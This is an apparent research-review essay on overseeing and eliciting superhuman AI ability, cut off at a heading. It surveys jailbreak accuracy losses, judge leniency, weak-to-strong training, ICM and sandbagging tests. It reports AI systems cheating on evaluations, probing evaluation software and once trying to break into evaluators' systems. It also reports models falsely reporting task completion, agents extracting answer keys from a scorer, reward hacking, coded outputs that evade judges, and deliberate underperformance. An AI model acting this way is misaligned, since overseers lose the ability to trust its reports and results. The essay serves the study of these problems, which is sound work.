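Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across all jailbreaks and benchmarks, while Opus 4.6, the strongest model, lost an average of 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The table gives both models' accuracy with and without a jailbreak, and each benchmark's reasoning gap, which is how many percentage points models gained by reasoning before answering.

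| Benchmark | Reasoning gap | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 82.2% to 55.1% (33% lost) | 89.9% to 87.8% (2% lost) |
| ProtocolQA | 7 | 53.7% to 37.5% (30% lost) | 66.7% to 66.7% (nothing lost) |
| VCT Text | 7 | 47.9% to 32.7% (32% lost) | 71.9% to 67.4% (6% lost) |
| CloningScenarios | 17 | 57.6% to 39.7% (31% lost) | 97.0% to 73.2% (25% lost) |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 64.6% to 39.1% (39% lost) | 92.4% to 87.3% (6% lost) |

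Most of the 7.7% loss comes from CloningScenarios, a set of long problems about laboratory cloning. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at this setting still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five benchmarks.

Performance seems to drop more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, since there are only five benchmarks and they differ in other ways. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort doesn't fit the pattern especially well, because it lost only 6% on the benchmark with the largest reasoning gap.

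A preliminary experiment with longer tasks fits the pattern better. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating to other agents, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. But when the jailbreak used a cipher, the agent kept lapsing into plain text, which a real monitor would have detected. A more skilled attacker might also have preserved more of the agent's ability.

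Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for stronger models, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different attacks. A cipher lowers the accuracy of a model that cannot decode it, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. PAIR, which Zhu and colleagues did not test, surrounds the question with invented context, and greater ability may help less with that.

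The attack that best evaded Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum effort by only 2%. The researchers advise developers not to rely on this jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

All of these figures come from harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues assume that a model would lose about as much on the harmful requests the jailbreaks were designed for, which is hard to check without an answer key for those requests.

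### What the measurement requires

To measure a jailbreak tax, researchers need ground truth and a baseline score from the same model without restrictions. Nikolić and colleagues state both requirements and designed their benchmarks to meet them. They suggest that developers could make baselines possible for truly harmful tasks by giving researchers access to models without refusal training.

A superhuman task may have neither an answer key nor a reliable baseline. There is no answer key for the list of flaws in the browser, for example. A helpful-only model is a reasonable baseline if refusals are all that keep the model from showing its full ability. But a model that imitates human reviewers or underperforms on purpose may do so even when its refusals are removed, so the helpful-only version may also fall short of what the model can do.

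Suppose that a model shows only a fraction c of its true accuracy in both tests. The measured loss is then

1 − (c × Acc) / (c × Acc₀) = 1 − Acc / Acc₀.

Because c cancels, a model that shows half its ability in both tests has the same measured tax as one that shows all of it. The tax measures the ability lost to the jailbreak, but not any ability the model was already failing to show.

Without an answer key, evaluators have to rely on a judge's verdicts, and a lenient judge will miss much of the accuracy lost to a jailbreak. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, and a jailbreak cuts the model's true accuracy by half, from 90% to 45%. The judge's acceptance rate falls from 95% to 72.5%, which looks like a loss of only 24%.

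### How far to trust an accepted answer

An overseer who wants to use a model's work has a more practical problem, which is how likely an answer is to be right once the judge has accepted it. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. Suppose that the judge accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted answers then consist of p right ones and (1 − p)f wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right with probability

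p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers to a hard problem set are right, so p = 0.1. A judge with f = 0.01 accepts those 100 and nine of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is 92% likely to be right. A judge with f = 0.2 still rejects four out of five wrong answers, but it accepts the other 180, so an accepted answer is only 36% likely to be right.

| Share of answers that are right (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 |
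|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 53% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% | 5% |

Harder tasks need better judges. For at least 90% of accepted answers to be right, f can be no higher than 11% when half of all answers are right, 1.2% when a tenth are, and 0.11% when a hundredth are. But the tasks a model seldom gets right are often the ones its judge understands least. If a judge had the same f as the official judge in Chao and colleagues' benchmark (0.116), only about half of the answers it accepted would be right at p = 0.1.

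Someone who jailbreaks a model to get an exploit can bring f close to zero by running the code, and can therefore throw away ninety-nine failures and keep the one that works.

### Why training against the judge raises f

So far f has been a fixed property of the judge, but it also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose that wrong answers come in several kinds, that kind i makes up a share wᵢ of them, and that the judge accepts that kind at a rate fᵢ. Then f is the average

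f = Σ wᵢfᵢ.

Reinforcement learning makes accepted answers more common. If one round of training changes the share of each kind in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the new average is

f′ = Σ wᵢfᵢ² / Σ wᵢfᵢ = f + Var(fᵢ) / f,

where Var(fᵢ) is the variance of the acceptance rates across the wrong answers. A variance cannot be negative, so f goes up unless every kind of wrong answer fools the judge equally often. The judge itself stays the same while the model's mistakes move to where the judge is weakest.

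For example, suppose 2% of a model's wrong answers are polished enough to fool the judge half the time and the other 98% never fool it, so f = 0.01. After one such round, all the remaining wrong answers are polished and f = 0.5.

Real training is more gradual, and it also rewards right answers, so p should rise too. The result depends on whether being right generalizes to new problems as readily as looking right. On problems the model can learn to solve, training may well increase the share of accepted answers that are right. But if p stays at 0.1 while f rises from 0.01 to 0.5, that share falls from 92% to 18%.

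Wang's 2026 experiment with school mathematics indicates the size of the effect. Assuming the judge accepted every correct answer, f rose from 36% to 88% during training, and the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 58% to 27%. An overseer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have missed this reward hacking and concluded that training was going well.

### Answers that people cannot assess

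Human judges have limits in jailbreak research too. Wang and colleagues let their judges use the undefended model for help, for instance to translate a response in a language they couldn't read. They note in an appendix that a prompt could in theory make the model give its harmful answer in a code and treat the coded text as gibberish whenever anyone asked about it. A judge who didn't know the code would then miss the harm, even with the model's help.

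They could not find a prompt that did all this, so the problem remains theoretical. They expected it to matter more as models become much more powerful, because models may then produce output that people cannot judge and may be compromised as assistants.

In that scenario, the attacker can still understand the answer because they chose the code, and only the developer's judge cannot. In superhuman elicitation, there may be no person who understands the answer. The overseer both asks for it and judges it, and the model may be the only party able to identify what is wrong with it.

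*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could affect AI safety research once AI agents do much of it. The paper places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people can still find them easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one.

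They give several reasons why people may miss more errors in AI research than in human research, even if no model is trying to deceive them:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook, which is the rise in f again.
- Agents make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might, for instance, put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so tip off the model under test.
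- Some correct solutions may rest on concepts or arguments that people are unable to follow.

Agents can also produce far more work than people have time to read carefully.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. At p = 0.1, an answer that passes both is then right 74% of the time, compared with 36% for one judge. A third independent judge raises this to 93%, but if all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 36%. Bowkis and colleagues expect judges' mistakes to overlap a lot, because AI agents often share weights, training data and reward models, and human reviewers share biases. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same assumption.

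Human science has always had this problem and has usually overcome it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiment and Einstein's theory ended the belief. Later work exposes the errors it depends on, which is also how the gaps in the first scan of Firefox were found. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research cannot count on this, since researchers might discover only after releasing a model that it was unsafe.

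The paper presents an argument with no experiment of its own, so it contains no estimate of how common such errors will be. The argument is strongest where nobody can test a conclusion before acting on it. It is weaker for a browser, because engineers can fix most flaws after someone finds them, although an attacker may find them first.

### Right answers reached by cheating

Even a perfect check on the answer can mislead an evaluator about what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Success is very easy to check, since a program only has to compare two strings. But a model can also obtain the flag without the skill the test is supposed to measure, by searching the internet for a solution or probing the evaluation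 software until it leaks the answer.

AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut to the goal. The model need not intend to deceive. Every model AISI tested for this behaviour attempted it, although no prompt had suggested it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

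In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Impossible tasks provide ground truth without anyone having to solve them. When p = 0, every reported success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding problems, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29% of its attempts. These tests show how a model behaves when it cannot succeed, though it may behave better on tasks it can do.

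AISI used a language model to read the full record of each attempt and detect cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models worked poorly because they did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

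AISI also reviews the records behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Manual review takes time and isn't always enough. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A jailbreaker has much less reason to care how the model got its answer, because a working exploit still works if the model copied it from a website. An evaluator needs to know, because a flag obtained through a leak is no evidence of hacking skill, though it may be evidence of another, perhaps more worrying, skill. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research. On such tasks, the finished work may not show that the model took a shortcut.

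### Proofs that a program can check

People can sometimes judge a model's work even after the model surpasses them, and mathematics in 2026 is a clear example.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than standard methods give is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI's version felt like something written by "someone who's on psychedelics". A day after the release, hardly anyone understood any of the 372 results that had come out with it.

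The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that makes every step of an argument explicit enough for a program to check. The program only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no insight into the subject. A human who judged the proof by how sensible the text seemed might well have rejected it, even though it was correct.

The proof assistant Lean can also check proofs that are, in practice, too long for a person to read. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the Lean proof at 17.4 million lines. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. When OpenAI announced in September that its model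 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

A proof checker makes f practically zero, so an accepted proof is almost certainly right however small p is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model to get the 372 results, a yield of 9%. If the model had offered a wrong proof for each of the other problems, a judge with f = 0.2 would have accepted about 726 of these proofs, nearly twice the number of real results, while Lean would have accepted none.

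Superhuman work is therefore hard to oversee when it is hard to check, and greater ability makes checking harder only on some tasks. A simple program can verify the Unique Games proof, although every mathematician who had tried to find one had failed. By contrast, a lay judge cannot tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work, even though plenty of experts can.

In the mathematical case, Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but people still have to make sure that this statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues list comparing the two as a separate step from the certificate. This is far less work than following the proof, but an overseer shouldn't leave it to the model, because a model that writes its own formal statement could pass the check in Lean by proving something easier. Only 42% of the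 372 results came with a complete certificate, so mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest themselves.

Even a perfect checker can only assess the answers a model produces. Confirming the proofs OpenAI released, for example, doesn't show whether the same model could have solved another thousand of the 4,000 problems with better prompting or more effort.

The browser's maker could try to borrow the mathematicians' method and ask the model for a formal proof that the program has no flaws of a particular kind, instead of a list of flaws and an assurance that the list is complete. The engineers would not need to understand the proof, but they would have to specify precisely what the browser should and should not do, which would be an enormous job for a program of that size. The proof would also not cover any kind of flaw they forgot to rule out.

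## Eliciting ability without reliable labels

Most tasks don't allow a formal proof, so an overseer who wants to train a model to give better answers needs labels, which are correct answers to example problems. On a superhuman task nobody can supply these reliably, and fine-tuning on people's best guesses can teach the model their mistakes. Researchers have tried replacing human labels with labels from a weaker model, labels for easier problems, and labels the model produces itself. All of these can fail even without an adversary, because training on the labels may produce something other than what the overseer wanted.

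### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed studying the problem with a weak model in place of the human overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. To estimate the best the larger model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

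PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a test score and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The hope was that the teacher would not need to teach the student anything new. A model that can write complicated code has presumably learned to tell whether code does what a user asked for, so flawed labels might be enough to show which of its abilities the task requires. The worry was that the student would copy the teacher, including its mistakes, because training rewards this.

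On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. But stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the setting closest to commercial practice.

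The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. On a yes-or-no task, a student that made no mistakes would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right, so any agreement beyond that means they share some errors. Stopping the training early reduced the copying, but the researchers needed correct answers to know when to stop. Larger students copied less than smaller ones.

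Burns and colleagues warn that human supervision of a superhuman model could go worse than their experiments did. A model trained on human writing has had plenty of practice at imitating people and might simply predict the labels they would give, whereas the student models in the experiments had no particular practice at imitating small language models. The benchmark skills had also probably appeared in some form in the students' original training text, which may have made them easier to elicit than a skill no human has written about.

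#### Better methods, and how far they carry

Theorists have since tried to explain how a student can outperform its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assumed the student had an advantage over the teacher. The student could represent more, its training discouraged overfitting more strongly, or its training stopped before it had learned all the teacher's errors.

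A more practical approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels was right, and kept only the labels that scored highest. In one experiment, the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly and a larger student 73.8%. Training on randomly chosen labels from the teacher raised the student to only 74.7%, but training on the filtered labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels.

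The filter itself has to learn from correct labels, though these can come from a different source. It worked on a new benchmark in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. An overseer would therefore need a task that people can label and that resembles the superhuman one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the whole research problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The teacher and student models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude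 Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also found ways to score well without learning anything from the teacher. On a mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Their legitimate progress depended on that program too, because they could improve their methods only by comparing PGRs, which nobody can calculate without an answer key.

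### Training on easier problems

People who cannot label hard problems can often label easy ones. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model trained on the easy problems also improves on the hard ones.

The evidence for it is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, describe one earlier study in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data, and another in which training on the hardest examples worked best. They suspected that human judgments of difficulty were partly to blame for the disagreement, so they measured difficulty from the test results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing,

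P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher.

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, some models did worse than before training.

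Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were poor predictors of which questions were hard for the models. This might help overseers, because the problems people can label may include many that are hard for the model. But overseers also cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to judge how far the training problems are from the ones that matter.

Training on easy logic puzzles improved a model's accuracy even without correct labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on puzzles about two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. Three rounds of training without correct answers raised overall accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%. A single round with a checker that had the answers reached 46.6%, and adding such a round after the unsupervised ones raised accuracy to about 53%. Training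 without the checker had therefore not brought the model to its limit.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced it for pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The method assumes that such a model already has concepts like mathematical correctness, and it searches for a set of labels that fits one of them.

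ICM scores a whole set of labelled examples, D, on two properties. Mutual predictability is how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. Labels that follow a single concept score well, because the model can infer the concept from the other examples and apply it. Random labels score badly, because they give the model no pattern to apply.

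A set in which every label is "true" is also very predictable, which is why ICM checks logical consistency as well. The researchers supply simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, and I(D) counts the violations. The total score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts.

#### A small example

Take four statements, adapted from an example in the ICM paper:

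1. Lying does less harm than honesty.
2. Honesty does less harm than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test does less harm than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code does less harm than cheating on a software test.

Exactly one of statements 1 and 2 can be true, and the same goes for 3 and 4. The table compares four ways to label them, with α = 1, natural logarithms and invented probabilities. For simplicity, each label in a row has the same probability given the other three. I(D) counts each contradiction twice, once for each statement in the pair.

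| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.2 | 4 | −4.2 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.4 | 0 | −6.4 |

ICM picks the second row, which labels honesty and correct code as the less harmful choices. The third row reverses all of these labels and is just as consistent, but ICM rejects it only because the model learned in pretraining to associate "harm" with lying and cheating. If the model had learned the opposite, ICM would have picked the third row.

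The researchers actually start with α = 50, which in this example would give the all-true labels −14.3 and the correct ones −21.1, so the wrong set would score higher. Maximising the score alone also left many contradictions in their experiments, so they made the search repair them directly.

#### The search

Four statements allow only 16 sets of labels, but a thousand statements allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to compare. ICM therefore builds up a good set gradually:

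1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and choose the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to label the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score, a negative number, and T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search.
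5. Repeat from step 2.

With the researchers' settings, T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after a thousand steps. A change that lowers the score by 2 therefore has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step, but only about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

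The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for fine-tuning.

#### What ICM achieved

Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% on a test of common misconceptions. At judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, models trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

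The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

One test of a superhuman skill used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the post more likely to be by the man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% with ICM's labels, the same as with correct labels. Prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. The overseers therefore got better answers from the model than they could have given themselves.

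*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), a follow-up co-written by one of ICM's creators, makes this result less impressive. The same model scored about 75% on the blog posts when simply asked, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may explain part of the difference. With correct labels in the prompt, the model reached about 78%. The ability was superhuman, but the model's plain answers already showed most of it, so ICM had little left to elicit.

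Shrivastava and colleagues also came close to ICM's results with simpler methods, including bootstrapping, which puts the model's own predictions back into the prompt as examples for the next round. But these methods gained little from larger datasets, while fine-tuning on more correct labels added about ten percentage points.

#### Why coherent labels are often right

Coherent labels need not be true. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study a close relative of ICM that picks the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. They prove a lower bound on the method's worst-case accuracy when a few correct labels are also available. The bound is best when the probabilities learned in pretraining are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. On this account, the supervision comes from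 pretraining, and the search for coherence only uses it.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the results of reinforcement learning also depend on a model's earlier training. They replaced the usual check for correct answers with rewards based on the model's own outputs. When they rewarded agreement with the model's most common answer, only models specialised in mathematics made lasting improvements. One other model improved at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. Rewarding the model's confidence led to collapse in every setting.

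A Llama model that had failed in these experiments learned much better after Rahman and colleagues trained it on more mathematical text and on worked solutions. However, they had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this remedy requires reliable labels at an earlier stage and may not be available for a task that nobody can do.

### When the model follows a different concept

The ICM researchers also designed a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The sun poem was always the right choice, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

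The model could surely have found the word "sun" if the instructions had mentioned it. But the sun has no special place in the model's concept of a good poem, so nothing led a search for coherent labels to favour poems that mention it. The researchers would say the preference they wanted was not salient to the model. A concept is salient if the model readily applies it to the task as described.

Neither refusal nor deliberate underperformance contributed to this failure. A jailbreaker would not have had the problem, because jailbreakers usually know what they want and can describe it. Someone who wants poems about the sun, for example, can ask for them.

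In superhuman elicitation, specifying the target is part of the problem. The browser's engineers want the model to find every flaw an attacker could use, but they cannot describe kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of yet. A low attack success rate does not measure whether the model has understood what they want, because a model can block every forbidden request and still misunderstand a permitted one.

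Burns and colleagues suspected that low salience was also one reason for their poor results on chatbot preferences. Before showing the student any weak labels, they trained it on the conversations without the human ratings to make the subject more salient. This improved PGR by about 10–20%.

Whether a concept is salient can also depend on whose judgment the overseer asks for. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries would answer opinion surveys. On average, ICM's labels worked as well as correct ones (71.7% accuracy against 71.2%). Compared with an unaided model, predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. An overseer who saw only the average would not know which countries' predictions to distrust.

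### The 2026 stress tests

The instructions in the poem test never mentioned the intended concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that models can follow the wrong concept even when the instructions name the right one.

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for methods that elicit ability without reliable labels. In a typical benchmark, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested the methods on two Llama models from 2024.

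Some of their methods used prompts, including bootstrapping, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. Others used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An unsupervised probe looks for a pattern that gives opposite scores to a claim and its denial, while an easy-to-hard probe is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

#### Prominent but irrelevant features

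The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model than a professor's opinion.

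Another dataset contained political statements, each with one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether news-site comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

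#### Unbalanced examples

An overseer looking for rare failures may have almost no examples of them. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less. The easy-to-hard probe did not use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

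Imbalanced training data did not always make the probes worse. On the mathematics problems, two kinds of unsupervised probe worked at least as well when every training example was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers. The probes did significantly worse when every example was right. An overseer who does not know the balance of the data therefore cannot easily predict how it will affect the probes.

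#### Questions with no definite answer

Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments. A good method would give firm scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the political claims. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on mathematics and Var(X) is the variance when both kinds of question are mixed equally. If a method treats both kinds alike, the result is 50%. If it gives every political claim the same score, midway between those for right and wrong solutions, the result is 100%.

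No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some did well on the mathematics itself. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter March account of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels were coherent, but the questions had no correct answers.

#### Two proposed remedies

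One proposed remedy was ensembling, which combines many unsupervised probes in the hope that at least one has found the right concept. The other was to combine unsupervised training with easy-to-hard training. The unsupervised part would find concepts prominent in the hard examples, and the labelled easy examples would rule out irrelevant ones.

Both remedies helped only in some cases. One kind of ensemble separated factual accuracy from political leaning but still failed to separate sexual explicitness from toxicity. No existing or new method was reliable on all three challenges.

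Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM itself, fine-tune the models or test weak-to-strong training, and they had the models answer without reasoning first. A newer model that reasons before answering might follow the instructions better. They also concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic, since some methods learned to tell the two subjects apart. Still, the political statements are a fairly realistic test, and the methods failed on them even though the prompt plainly asked for factual accuracy.

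### Silent failure

The researchers could see these failures only because they had answer keys. Canavan and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods are most useful where there is no answer key, so a method could seem to work until it fails catastrophically. Their example is a system meant to detect AI models that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test it on real cases, because people would not know which ones it had missed.

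Shrivastava and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to reproduce ICM with its original code and settings. On the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The researchers would have needed correct answers to know when to stop. An overseer without those answers would have let the search finish and trained on the bad labels.

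Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets that pose the same difficulties as the intended use. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post worried that developers would respond with the smallest fix that passes the latest test. One of the researchers replied that a method would be worth using for some purposes if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people. That standard seems reasonable where mistakes are tolerable or someone will eventually notice them, but the tests can only cover difficulties somebody has thought of.

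The browser's maker could face all three challenges at once if it used such a method to label code as flawed or sound. Code that resembles well-known bugs may be more salient to the model than code an attacker could exploit in a new way. Almost all the examples would be sound, and the model may be unable to tell whether some of them are flawed. The engineers might not learn that the labels were wrong until after an attack.

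## Testing for models that underperform on purpose

The browser's engineers would know at once if the model refused to look for flaws, and they could reword the request or switch to a helpful-only version. If it instead reported eleven real flaws and deliberately left out a twelfth, they would see competent but incomplete work, and a model that had honestly missed the twelfth would have produced the same list.

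An evaluator needs to know how good an answer could have been to recognise that it is deliberately weak, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that evaluators may not know this. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* notes that most worries about misaligned models concern models that do well on purpose, for example by exploiting a reward. An overseer who watches for the usual warning signs, such as suspiciously high scores, will not notice a model that scores low on purpose.

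A score well below chance can be a sign of deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-option questions should still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. On 100 questions, guessing gives 12 or fewer right answers only about once in a thousand times, so someone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. The test also cannot catch a model that aims for a mediocre score, and it has no obvious equivalent when the task is to list software flaws.

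Training that removes refusals might also remove sandbagging, or it might cause it. If training corrects only explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists this among the ways developers could cause sandbagging by accident. To find out which happens, researchers need a model they know is underperforming.

### Password-locked models

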